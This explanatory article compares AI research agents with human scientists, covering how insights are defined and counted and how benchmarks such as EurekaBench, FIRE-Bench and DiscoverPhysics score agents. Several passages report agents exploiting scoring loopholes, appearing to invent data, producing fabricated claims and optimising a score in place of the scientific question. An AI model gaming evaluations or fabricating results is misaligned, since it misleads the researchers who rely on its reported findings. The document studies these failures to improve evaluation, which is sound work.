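# Comparing AI agents with human scientists on research output: how insights are defined, counted and judged

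## What is compared, and what counts as an insight

Companies and university groups now build AI systems that carry out scientific research with little or no human help. In studies mostly from 2025 and 2026, researchers compare the output of these systems with that of working scientists to see which produces more and better new knowledge. The results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers count. Some count proofs that a computer can check. Others count papers that introduce a new concept, or questions from an expert's list that a result can answer. How a system compares with scientists can therefore change with the measure used.

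### Research agents and the steps of research

A research agent is a language model that plans, runs code or experiments and writes up results over many steps with little or no human help. Developers and journalists often call such a system an "AI scientist". Examples in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* include Carl (from the company Autoscience Institute), The AI Scientist (from the Japanese company Sakana AI), and Robin and Kosmos (from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse). Robin searched the literature for a drug candidate against a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test the drug and analysed the data. Some agents also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent with an instruction document and two add-on skills chose its own questions and turned them into five finished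 papers, though AI reviewers rated their novelty low.

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and memory, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and starts the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. A model may do better in one harness than in another, so any comparison with scientists tests the model and harness together. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated part of their study for this reason. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with any provider's models, and then gave one of the two research questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly every failure in the first run occurred again in the second.

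Evaluators can measure an agent's work at four stages: idea, experiment, finding and paper. An idea is a proposal that nobody has tested. A finding is a single claim that a piece of research reports as a result, whether or not it is true, new or important. A paper combines many findings with an argument for why they matter.

Success at one step says little about the next. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI systems that run physical experiments, defines a valid-observation rate:

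valid-observation rate = valid observations ÷ attempted trials

The rate's denominator includes interrupted and failed trials, and a sound negative result counts as valid. A system with a high rate experiments carefully but may have discovered nothing. Papers are also misleading, because a finished manuscript looks like an achievement whatever it contains. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which only ten of thirty-seven manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in some of those that passed.

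### Three ways to run the comparison

Most evaluations use verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score, such as raising a benchmark number or checking a proof. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle data-science competitions, and RE-Bench gives agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. Kirgis and colleagues note that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap. But it limits evaluation to work whose success fits a metric chosen beforehand, and the score does not show how the agent reached its result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each model on each task. The agents mostly combined established techniques. When they departed from standard methods, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than produced a sound new approach.

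The second design sends agent-written papers to blind peer review, where the reviewers do not know that a machine wrote them. Its strength is that open-ended work is judged by the same standard as human work. Reviewers for a 2025 conference accepted three of four papers that Carl produced with varying amounts of human help. Three manuscripts from Sakana AI's system were submitted to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, one would probably have been accepted if the system's makers had not withdrawn it, as agreed in advance, and the other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

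The weakness is the reviewing. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gave some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues add that papers now cost so little to generate that a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Reviewers also seldom see the work behind a manuscript. Undark reports that when the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues tested two research agents, both sometimes seemed to invent data and then report results on the original data set. A reader of the finished paper would probably not notice.

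In the third design, experts who already know the question grade the answer. The purest case is the shadow evaluation, in which an agent tries to answer the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its work. The graders have spent months on the problem, and the agent cannot look up their answer. But they know that an AI system did the work, and they may prefer their own approach. Grading also takes days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers.

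### Rubrics, model judges and human baselines

Evaluators usually score open-ended research against a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance. One demanding rubric is used in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write a follow-up to each of fifteen recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes this rubric as a tree of yes-or-no criteria in three gates. The first gate tests research integrity by checking whether the reported values trace back to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. The second checks that the submission is complete, and the third checks whether the work meets the standard a scientist in the field would expect. A submission that fails a single counted criterion fails the gate. Nine agents handed in 135 submissions, of which 21 passed the first gate and none passed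 all three. A rule this strict keeps totals low, and a few submissions would probably have passed all three gates under a more lenient one.

A model judge, meaning a language model that scores research output in place of a human expert, graded those 135 submissions. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, went through every submission four times before the benchmark merged the verdicts. Sakana AI's researchers likewise built an automated reviewer that combines five separate model judgements. Repeated judging evens out chance variation but doesn't correct a bias that the judge brings to every reading. The business site Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with GPT-6 Astra about scientific quality in roughly two thirds of cases. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra was one of the nine contestants, and that it came first once the evaluators lowered the pass mark to 90%.

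An agent's score means little without a human baseline, which is the human work or score it is compared with. In some studies, people take the same test as the agent. On PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% on a subset where the human baseline was 41%, though those models are long out of date. In other studies, the baseline is published research, so a few hours of an agent's work are compared with work that took people years.

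### From observation to insight

Words such as "result" and "discovery" cover several different achievements. To distinguish them, suppose that fish die in a certain lake every August.

- **Observation:** the fish die, and they die in August.
- **Prediction:** a statistical model, fed with water temperatures and the records of earlier years, forecasts how many fish will die and in which week.
- **Mechanism:** algae bloom in the summer and die, and as they decay they use up the oxygen in the water, so the fish suffocate.
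- **Insight:** phosphate washing off the fields feeds the algae, so cutting phosphate should save the fish here and in other lakes with the same trouble.

A mechanism is an account of what produces an observation, stated well enough to predict new cases. The difference between a mechanism and a mere prediction appears when somebody intervenes. If the owners of the lake pump air into the water, someone who knows that the fish die from lack of oxygen will expect them to live. A statistical model that has learned only that hot Augusts bring dead fish will keep forecasting them, even if it had been right every year until then.

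An insight is a supported piece of understanding that applies beyond the data it came from. For example, an explanation of why fish are dying in one lake could be useful for other lakes, but the fish there may be dying of something else. Testing the explanation takes evidence from outside the original lake, or at least a good argument, whereas a program can check a forecast of fish deaths against recorded counts. Tasks with verifiable answers can therefore easily test prediction but can hardly test insight.

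Separating these levels matters because agents and scientists can differ at one level and not at another. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored predictions and insights separately on 26 scientific problems. Agents scored close to the human baseline on predictions but far below it on insights.

### An insight as a unit of discovery

Data visualisation researchers faced the problem of counting insights two decades ago. Visualisation tools turn large tables of numbers into pictures, and their stated purpose is insight, so researchers wanted to know how much insight each tool produced. In *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (2005), Saraiya, North and Duca defined an insight as any single remark a participant makes about the data, and called it "a unit of discovery".

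They recruited thirty volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field. Each explored one of three sets of gene-activity data with one of five programs, always one that was new to that volunteer. There were no set tasks. The volunteers first listed the questions they would want to ask of the data, then worked and talked aloud on video until they felt that they would learn nothing more. Afterwards the researchers went through the tapes and coded every distinct observation on several characteristics:

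- **Correctness:** a biologist and a visualisation expert decided together whether the observation misread the picture.
- **Domain value:** a biology expert gave it 1 to 5 points. "Gene A is high in experiment B" earns one or two, a statement about a particular process earns three, and one that confirms, denies or creates a hypothesis earns four or five.
- **Unexpectedness:** a directed insight answers one of the questions the volunteer had listed, and an unexpected one does not.
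- **Depth:** a broad insight gives an overview, while a deep one is focused and detailed, such as the remark that one gene follows the pattern of another with a delay.

They also recorded the time to each insight, its category, and whether it led to a new hypothesis.

In this scheme, depth means detail rather than explanation, although people usually mean explanation when they call a piece of science deep. Most of the remarks were broad, so Saraiya and colleagues did not pursue the measure.

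Which program did best depended on the measure. Spotfire produced the most insights and the highest total value. Users of Clusterview, a simpler program, reached their first insight soonest. HCE produced the fewest insights overall, and only its users reported incorrect ones. On the influenza virus data, however, it scored highest for value and yielded five unexpected insights. Only a few observations led to a new hypothesis. Participants with more biological training did no better than novices, which Saraiya and colleagues attributed partly to tools that did not link the data to biological knowledge.

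This definition is broad. "The fish die in August" would count as an insight, worth a point or two, and only the value scale separates it from the discovery about phosphate. Adding up the points is also a problem, because five trivial remarks at one point each equal one remark that creates a hypothesis. This did little harm with human volunteers who talked for less than two hours, but a research agent can produce thousands of correct trivial remarks.

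Insight studies did not settle on a standard. Four years later, Smuc, Mayr and colleagues (2009) observed in *To score or not to score?* that these studies still used varying definitions and measured different things. Studies of research agents now vary in the same ways.

### What current studies count

Older benchmarks for scientific AI scored answers the examiners already knew. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) describes a shift in newer benchmarks towards scoring a whole research process, which has introduced several new units of comparison.

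Geng and colleagues count insights using yes-or-no questions that scientists wrote, of the form "does the discovered mechanism explain this?" A submission earns a point for each insight that a judge can derive from it. An expert has therefore vouched for the importance of every point, but an agent earns nothing for a discovery the experts did not think of, a limit that Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Rediscovery tests have the same limit. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the main finding of an existing paper into "subdiscoveries" and checks an agent's work for each, so an original answer that departs from the paper would score badly.

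When there is no list to check against, evaluators can split the agent's report into statements and count the true ones, as they did for Kosmos. This method credits unexpected findings and penalizes fabricated ones. But a report can be accurate in every line and contain nothing new to a specialist, and a longer report will have more true statements than a shorter one.

Ideas come earlier in the research process and take far less work to judge, because nobody has to run the experiment. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, far more than any study of finished papers. The scientists rated machine-generated ideas, derived from their own papers, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them. These ratings are still guesses about how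 untested ideas would turn out, and *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) cites earlier work in which expert annotators often disagreed even about what counts as novel.

Scoring ideas one at a time also hides repetition, since an agent that proposes a hundred variants of one good idea could earn a hundred good ratings. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) therefore measures how widely a whole set of ideas spreads across a research area. It reports a breadth of 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a modest gap of about 7.5%.

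A fourth unit is the new concept. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports a study of 936 agents in which 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. Counting new concepts measures originality more directly than counting papers does, and padding cannot inflate the count. But it doesn't measure whether a concept is any good, and it gives no credit to a careful paper that uses familiar methods to overturn an old claim.

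The cleanest unit to count is a solved open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians posed the problem beforehand, nobody had an answer, and a program can often check the proof. The benchmark drawn from the larger collection in *OpenFrontiers* (2026) has 200 such problems, some from the list that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Each is stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Of the 200, 110 remained open into 2026 but have since been solved, and 90 were still open at the last check. Scoring involves almost no disputes over taste, but it gives no credit for partial progress or for asking a good question in the first place. A verified proof may also not help readers understand why the theorem is true, which makes it more like the forecast of dead fish than the explanation about oxygen.

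### How the unit can change the winner

In the lake example, the same two reports can be ranked differently depending on what counts as an insight. Suppose an agent's report contains an accurate forecast and forty correct statements about temperatures, dates and species, while a biologist's contains three statements, about algae, oxygen and phosphate. On a count of true statements, the agent wins by forty to three. If the reports are judged against an expert's list that covers why the fish die and what would save them, the biologist wins and the agent scores nothing. If the open problem was to forecast the deaths to within a week, only the agent has solved it.

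The same thing happens with real scores. On Geng and colleagues' problems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on predictive accuracy at 47.4%, just under the human 48.8%. On insight questions, Fable scored 42.4% and Astra 29.4%, against 69.7% for the human work. From the predictions alone, the two agents would look equal to each other and nearly equal to the humans. In the study of 936 agents, the ranking reverses between criteria. Times Higher Education reports that the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity, while the human papers scored higher on novelty and significance.

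*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends choosing the unit of comparison before collecting any data, because changing it later can make a completed experiment look like a valid one, or a system's single best result look like a discovery. A developer who runs an agent before choosing a measure can usually find one on which it does well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues against using any single score. It recommends separate scores for correctness, novelty, explanatory depth, significance and autonomy, among others, so that a high score for autonomy does not hide weak science.

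## Scoring agents against a list of expert insights

EurekaBench, which Geng and colleagues released in autumn 2026, defines the insights before any agent begins. With help from domain experts, they wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about 26 scientific problems. Each question represents one insight that a good explanation of the problem should support. In the standard test, the agent studies the problem in a simulator and submits an explanation without ever seeing the questions. A judge then determines how many of the questions that explanation can answer.

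### Problems and simulators

A problem starts from an observation that scientists want to explain. The agent is given the scientific background, the initial observations and what remains unclear, and has to find the mechanism. It can't raise worms or run a fusion reactor, so it experiments in software that Geng and colleagues provide.

| Science | Problems | What the agent experiments with |
|---|---|---|
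| Neuroscience | 10 | A simulated nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* (six problems); a model that predicts human brain scans from video, sound or text (four) |
| Astrophysics | 7 | Libraries of finished galaxy simulations with varying cosmology, dark matter, and feedback from stars and black holes |
| Plasma physics | 3 | Simulators of the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic fusion device |
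| Computer science | 3 | Small open language models that the agent can retrain or whose internal signals it can replace |
| Geophysics | 2 | Software for solving the equations of ice flow; a model of water moving through a river catchment |
| Chemistry | 1 | A machine-learned model of the energies and forces in organic reactions |

An "experiment" means different things across these sciences. In the worm simulator, the agent chooses which neurons to include, injects current into some of them, cuts connections and records how the activity changes. In astrophysics, it can only select and compare existing simulations. Neuroscience and astrophysics supply 17 of the 26 problems, so an average over all problems mostly reflects those two sciences.

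The agent hands in three files. One describes the mechanism in words, with the evidence for it, the rival explanations the agent rejected and the insights that follow. Another is a program that uses the mechanism to make predictions. The third is a laboratory notebook, which should include dead ends and surprises as well as successes. An agent that omits any of the three scores zero. The agent also knows from its instructions that an independent researcher with the same simulator will check whether the mechanism yields new insights, but it doesn't know which insights are on the list.

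### The Antarctic ice shelf problem

Antarctic ice flows off the land and out to sea, where it floats in thick sheets called ice shelves. The shelves hold back the ice behind them, so predictions of how much ice the continent will lose depend on how easily the shelves deform. Glaciologists describe this with a flow law. In its classic form, the rate of deformation grows as a power of the stress on the ice:

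deformation rate = A × stressⁿ

A measures how soft the ice is, and n, the stress exponent, measures how sharply it responds to extra stress.

The human work behind this problem is *Deep learning the flow law of Antarctic ice shelves* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which derived flow laws from data on the shelves themselves. According to SciTechDaily, the team trained a machine-learning model to fit satellite and airborne radar data from 2007 to 2018 while obeying known laws of ice movement. They found that the ice is anisotropic in the zone where a shelf stretches, meaning it resists deformation more in some directions than in others. Their viscosity maps also captured the suture zones, which are seams in the shelf that keep rifts from spreading.

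EurekaBench's agent gets an open-source package for solving physical equations. It writes its own solver for the momentum and mass of a floating ice shelf, then changes the shelf's viscosity, boundary conditions or shape to see how speed and thickness respond.

Measurements of speed and thickness can test the flow law's predictions, and the problem's nine insight questions test whether the law explains anything more. A glaciologist could use the published findings to explain how the suture zones limit rifts, or how the stress exponent near the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, governs the flow of ice into the sea. An agent might find a formula that closely fits the measured speeds but doesn't help explain either process.

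Geng and colleagues give the judge rules for answering these questions. The judge must start from the agent's mechanism and may use the simulator to work out what the mechanism implies. To answer "yes", it must lay out the steps by which the mechanism's own parts produce the insight. It may not give credit for an insight the agent merely asserts or for an answer drawn from the judge's background knowledge, and it may not repair or extend the mechanism.

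### From submission to score

Geng and colleagues test a submission in three ways. Constraint tests check that the mechanism agrees with assumptions that everyone in the field accepts. Prediction criteria measure how well the program's output matches the data. Insight questions receive the yes-or-no verdicts just described. For a problem with k constraints, m prediction criteria and n insight questions, the scores are:

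constraint result C = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k

predictive accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m) ÷ m

insight score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) ÷ n

conditioned score = C × (p₁ + … + p_m + s₁ + … + s_n) ÷ (m + n)

Each c is 1 if the mechanism respects the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Each p lies between 0 and 1, and each s is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two language models judge every submission, and the benchmark averages their scores.

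In a hypothetical example, a problem has three prediction criteria and nine insight questions. A submission's program earns 2.1 of 3 points for its predictions, and its mechanism supports three of the nine insights. Its predictive accuracy is 70% and its insight score is 33%. If the mechanism respects every constraint, the conditioned score is (2.1 + 3) ÷ (3 + 9), or 42.5%. If the mechanism breaks any constraint, C is 0 and the conditioned score is also 0, however good the predictions are.

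The formula gives insights more weight than predictions, because each question counts as much as each prediction criterion and there are more questions. In the invented case, an agent with perfect predictions and no insights would score 25%, while one with useless predictions and all nine insights would score 75%. EurekaBench averages about twelve questions per problem. For a reader who cares equally about forecasting and understanding, the two component scores are more useful than the combined score.

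### The results

The seven agents tested included three Claude models, two GPT models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their conditioned scores ranged from 12.9% to 29.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, but it was less than half the 63.7% that Geng and colleagues recorded for mechanisms discovered by human scientists. How fair that comparison is depends on the time and knowledge each side had.

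The agents trailed the human work mainly on insights, Fable by 27.3 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra by 40.3. On prediction, both trailed by 1.4 points.

On average, Fable and Astra both fall just short of the human figure for predictive accuracy, which doesn't support the claim in Geng and colleagues' abstract that agents surpass human scientists. Agents may well have beaten the human work on particular problems, but overall they are about level.

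Failed constraint tests account for much of the low conditioned scores. Astra failed them on 10 of the 26 problems, and every other agent failed them on more than half. Fable's conditioned score of 29.8% is well below both its prediction score and its insight score, which would be unlikely if it had met the constraints. The human score of 63.7% lies between its two components, as expected if the human work broke few constraints. These failures are more basic than a missed insight, because the constraints are assumptions that no competent person in the field would question. A mechanism can fit the recorded data and still contradict what every specialist knows about the animal or the plasma.

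The gap between predictive accuracy and insight score also differs between sciences. In neuroscience and computer science, agents did poorly on both. In geophysics, plasma physics and chemistry, they predicted better, but their insight scores were often far below their predictive accuracy. In astrophysics, the three Claude agents and two GPT agents had nearly identical predictive accuracy, between 67.1% and 69.8%, but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

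### How loosely prediction and insight are linked

If a better forecast usually came from a deeper explanation, a benchmark could score the forecast alone and save a great deal of expert labour. Geng and colleagues tested this by ranking the agents on each problem twice, once by predictive accuracy and once by insight score, and comparing the rankings with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the measure works like this:

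tau = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. The average over the problems was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.32. In 39.9% of the untied pairs, the agent with the better predictions had the lower insight score. Two unrelated rankings would disagree in about half of the pairs, so knowing which agent predicts better only slightly helps in guessing which one has the higher insight score.

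Noise may explain part of the weak link between prediction and insight scores. With about twelve questions per problem, one changed verdict moves an insight score by about eight points, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores. The result also rests on only seven agents, several of them very close in predictive accuracy, and a wider range of agents would probably show a stronger link. Still, a prediction score is a poor substitute for an insight score when choosing between leading agents.

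### What the agent found and what the judge worked out

In the main evaluation, an agent gets credit for an insight that its mechanism supports, even if the agent never noticed the insight. The judge has access to the simulator and may have done the last part of the reasoning. This is a reasonable way to grade a mechanism, since scientists have long found consequences of theories that the inventors missed. But the score measures how much a capable reader can get from the mechanism, not how much the agent understood.

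Geng and colleagues therefore ran a second, stricter evaluation, in which the judge had no simulator and could answer "yes" only if the agent had explicitly stated the insight and run an experiment to test it. An experiment that the agent ran to tune its program did not count, even if the result was relevant to the question. If a question asked why something happens, the agent had to have tested the explanation, not just shown that it happens.

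Every agent scored lower under these rules. Fable fell furthest, from 42.4% to 22.7%, but still scored highest. Nearly half of its credit in the main evaluation therefore came from insights that it had not itself stated and tested to the judge's satisfaction. The stricter evaluation both removes the simulator and raises the standard of proof, so the drop can't show how much each change contributed. In 6.7% of cases, however, the judges credited an insight from the experiment records that they could not derive from the submitted mechanism, so an agent sometimes learned something and left it out of its explanation.

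### Telling the agent what to look for

An agent might miss insights because it cannot find them or because it works on something else. To investigate this, Geng and colleagues gave Fable extra guidance on two problems. The "Neural dynamics" problem is to determine how the overall state of the worm's nervous system affects the activity of a single neuron. The "ARC tokamak" problem is to explain why two models of a planned fusion device agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two in the power it produces.

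One version of the guidance gave Fable only the criteria that a good mechanism should be accurate, extend to new cases and open up new research. This raised the contribution of insights to the conditioned score by 10.0 points on neural dynamics and 7.9 on the tokamak. The other version included the insight questions in the task and raised the contribution by 32.5 and 15.8 points.

So on these two problems, Fable could reach insights that it had not gone looking for. The larger gains call for caution because a question can reveal part of its answer. Asking why suture zones stop rifts, for example, tells the agent that suture zones matter and that rifts stop there. Geng and colleagues call this setting unnatural, since scientists facing a new phenomenon do not know in advance what its explanation will teach them. The general hint reveals far less, so its smaller gains are better evidence that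 the agent's aim matters. Even so, these results cover only one agent on two problems, and because the gains are in conditioned scores, some of them could come from breaking fewer constraints.

### What experts found in the experiment records

Domain experts also read the mechanisms and notebooks of Fable and Astra, mainly on the neuroscience and plasma physics problems. They identified ten kinds of failure and illustrated them with extracts. The experts reviewed only selected submissions, so the extracts show how agents go wrong but not how often.

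One recurring failure was to treat a scientific question as an optimisation task. The river catchment problem uses a model with 15 adjustable properties, such as how the soil stores water or how the snow melts, and the agent must recover their values from noisy records of streamflow. Fable found that many records do not determine some of these properties. Because the score measured absolute error, it answered with a value from the middle of the permitted range for each undetermined property. This was a sensible way to limit the points lost, but the experts objected that improving the recovery procedure did not address the scientific question, which in such a case might be why the fitting keeps favouring particular values.

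Agents also built on choices they never tested. Fable had no photographs for its study of how the brain represents objects, so it drew pictures with a program. It then rated the objects itself for properties such as cuteness, and fitted a model linking its ratings to the simulated brain responses. The drawings' curves and textures varied with the ratings because of how Fable had drawn them, so a good fit might reflect only Fable's drawing choices and not how the brain represents objects. Fable admitted this limitation in its statement of the mechanism but did not resolve it.

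Agents often noticed a problem but did not follow it up. On the tokamak problem, Fable recognised that one result might be a numerical artefact caused by the simulator's lower limit on diffusion, but did not test this by lowering the limit. On the same problem, Astra found how the plasma responded to temperature and density gradients, but never explored whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the device's performance. Inc. Russia reports much the same habit from *Into the Unknown*, where agents often documented a problem instead of fixing it. That benchmark uses other tasks and asks for whole papers, so the habit is probably not specific to EurekaBench.

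In the worm problems, agents often stopped before reaching the behaviour they were supposed to explain. Fable described how signals in the nervous system end a bout of turning, but did not simulate a worm turning. It also watched a bout for six seconds, saw no change, and concluded that nothing in the circuit adapts slowly. The observation rules out adaptation within six seconds, but not over longer periods.

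The same experts also recorded good scientific practice. In one worm circuit, Astra tested whether inhibition weakens a neuron's response to a rhythm by lowering the neuron's voltage or by letting more current leak away. Astra added just enough excitation to hold the voltage steady to within a ten-thousandth of a millivolt, and the response still shrank about 36-fold, so a change of resting voltage could not be the cause. Fable withdrew its claim that the simulated brain responds less to repeated speech after it repeated a passage and found a stronger response the second time. It then attributed the earlier effect to the passage's position in the recording. Both agents can evidently design a decisive experiment, at least when the question is narrow, but they were less reliable at choosing which question deserved one.

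### How far to trust the insight score

The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also among the seven agents under test. A model may give higher scores to explanations written in its own style or that of a related model. Geng and colleagues averaged the scores of one judge from each of two companies, which reduces any such bias but does not remove it. The link between prediction and insight remains loose with either judge alone, as the proportion of reversed pairs is 41.8% with Opus and 42.8% with Sol. A close ranking of two agents from rival companies would be less reliable.

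A judge can also be too generous. Geng and colleagues warn that their judges may accept a confident conclusion without establishing that it follows from the mechanism, and the expert readers thought some verdicts too kind. On the tokamak problem, a fusion specialist preferred Fable's submission to the others they had read, but thought it closer to a master's student's work than to a researcher's. If confident prose misleads the judges, agents' scores are probably too high and the true gap to the human work is wider. A judge of limited ability might instead fail to see what a correct but unfamiliar mechanism implies, and so penalise the kind of original answer that a discovery benchmark ought to reward.

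The fixed list has a similar effect, since it gives no credit for discoveries that the experts did not foresee. In its notebook, for example, Astra gave the brain-scan model two sound recordings that were identical for the first 25 seconds and different afterwards. The predicted responses already differed in the first ten seconds, so the model lets later sound influence earlier brain activity. Anyone who uses the model would want to know this, but the finding earns no credit when the question is about how the brain processes speech.

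In that case, as in any simulated experiment, an agent can discover only how the simulator works, which may differ from how nature works. Geng and colleagues checked their chemistry model against published quantum-chemical calculations of 30 transition states, the short-lived arrangements of atoms through which a reaction passes. The model reproduced 29 of them. This supports the accuracy of the chemistry model, but the check didn't cover the worm or brain-scan problems.

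Astra may also have lost points for its honesty. On the worm navigation problem, it wrote that the folder of observations was empty and that the task did not define the signals it was supposed to explain. It asked for clarification, ran two simulations, and said it had not established a mechanism. Fable chose the neurons it thought relevant and proceeded. Astra made similar disclaimers on two other worm problems. A refusal supports no insights, so it scores poorly even when it is the correct response to missing information. This difference in behavior could explain some of the 13-point gap between the two agents, though there are too few extracts to tell how much.

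All but one of the 26 problems come from published research, so an agent may have seen some of the conclusions in training. Such contamination would raise its insight score and is therefore unlikely to explain a score that is too low.

### Recovering published conclusions

Other benchmarks avoid writing new questions and use the conclusion of an existing paper as the answer key. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, ask agents to rediscover established findings by designing experiments, running them and drawing conclusions. The 30 core tasks concern the behaviour of language models, a subject in which an experiment needs only a computer, and ten more tasks come from other fields. The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's claims that are right, with recall, the share of the published finding that it recovers:

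F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Leading agents scored below 50 out of 100, and repeated runs of the same agent gave very different results. Measuring precision makes the score harder to inflate than a count of insights. An agent that submits fifty guesses, hoping some will match, loses points for the wrong ones, whereas EurekaBench's insight score does not deduct points for false claims. But under precision, an agent also loses points for a true conclusion that the paper's researchers did not reach.

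If a paper's findings are wrong, an answer key based on them will be wrong too. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, addresses this by checking the findings first. According to the Brbić Lab, one program proposes insights from a published study, others match them to the study's own code and assemble the scripts into a workflow, and human reviewers then run it. Only insights that the reviewers can reproduce go into the benchmark. This protects agents from losing points for missing a false finding. It also limits the benchmark to insights that a script can demonstrate, which would rarely include an argument for why a result matters in another field.

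An agent's score depends on how much help it receives as well as on the answer key. For BixBench3, Edison Scientific took computational biology papers and gave agents the raw data, a research objective and a general plan of the analyses to run. A program then compared the resulting tables with those of the original study. Since the plan comes with the task, the score measures whether an agent can carry out a prescribed analysis. Even with this help, the 13 models averaged between 0.0 and 0.48 out of 1 across 20 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. Attempts lasted 6.8 hours on average.

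In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave agents no plan to follow. The agents receive the experimental context and measurements that record where in a tissue each signal comes from, and must recover the biological claim by whatever method they choose. Answers use a controlled vocabulary, so a program can grade them without a model judge. The team's company, LatchBio, reports that the best combinations of model and harness passed 8 of 72 attempts, or about 11%. The models date from the first half of 2026 and newer ones have since overtaken them, and the pass rate isn't directly comparable with BixBench3's partial credit. Still, the all-or-nothing grade shows how seldom an agent got from raw data to the right conclusion using a method it chose itself. The grade gives little information about where the other attempts failed,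 so Diks and colleagues added rubrics for "chokepoints", the decisions that any sound analysis would have to get right.

All of these benchmarks start from published conclusions, which an agent might remember, so a high score could reflect memory instead of discovery. Low scores are easier to interpret, because the agent failed to recover the conclusions despite any help from memory.

### Worlds with invented physics

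For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours, so that agents could not answer from memory. In some worlds, gravity weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate. Others have several species of particle that affect one another differently, forces that change over time, or invisible matter that can be detected only by its pull.

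*DiscoverPhysics* scores an agent on how well it predicts the motion of particles and whether it can explain the laws of their world. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which reuses three of the worlds, describes the procedure. The agent has 16 rounds, and in each it can run a batch of experiments and see slightly noisy results. It can also ask a tool to fit a candidate law to the data so far. At the end, a model judge marks the agent's explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric that an expert wrote for that world. The passing threshold is 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 1.

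The strongest of eleven models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure. Suppose two particles drift together more slowly than Newton's law predicts. If the only difference is how quickly gravity weakens with distance, the agent can try exponents until one fits. If an unseen third body is pulling on both particles, no exponent will fit everywhere, so the agent has to think of the unseen body and then place more particles to locate it.

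This is close to what the experts found in EurekaBench's notebooks, where agents tuned a model well but were slower to question what it left out. The agreement is informative because the two benchmarks have different weaknesses. Wiemann and colleagues wrote the laws of their invented worlds, so their rubric can't be wrong about the science and no agent can have read the answer. EurekaBench has neither advantage, but its questions connect a mechanism to the rest of a real science, such as how a flow law for ice affects the stability of a continent's edge. An invented world has no wider science, so passing that benchmark shows that an agent found a mechanism but doesn't test whether it could also say what the mechanism is good for.

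## Counting findings when there is no list

Often nobody can list the insights in advance, as when a laboratory gives an agent a new data set and asks what it contains. The agent returns a long report. Before comparing it with a scientist's report, evaluators have to decide how many findings it contains and which should count.

### Five steps from a report to a count

A full count takes five steps, though most evaluators carry out only some of them.

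1. Split the report into separate claims. "The fish die in August because decaying algae use up the oxygen" contains at least two, one about when the fish die and one about why. Finer splitting raises the count without adding knowledge, so both sides' reports need the same rule.
2. Check the claims. Experts repeat the analysis or search the literature. As one claim can take hours, they usually check a random sample and assume that the rest are correct at the same rate.
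3. Merge claims that repeat one another in different words.
4. Remove what specialists in the field already knew.
5. Keep the findings that an expert would pursue, for example by running an experiment to test them.

Suppose an agent and a team of biologists both study thirty years of records from the lake with the dying fish. The agent reports 100 findings and the biologists report 10. These numbers are invented.

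| Findings left after each step | Agent | Biologists | Agent to biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Correct | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| Distinct | 40 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| New to specialists | 12 | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| Worth pursuing | 3 | 4 | 3 to 4 |

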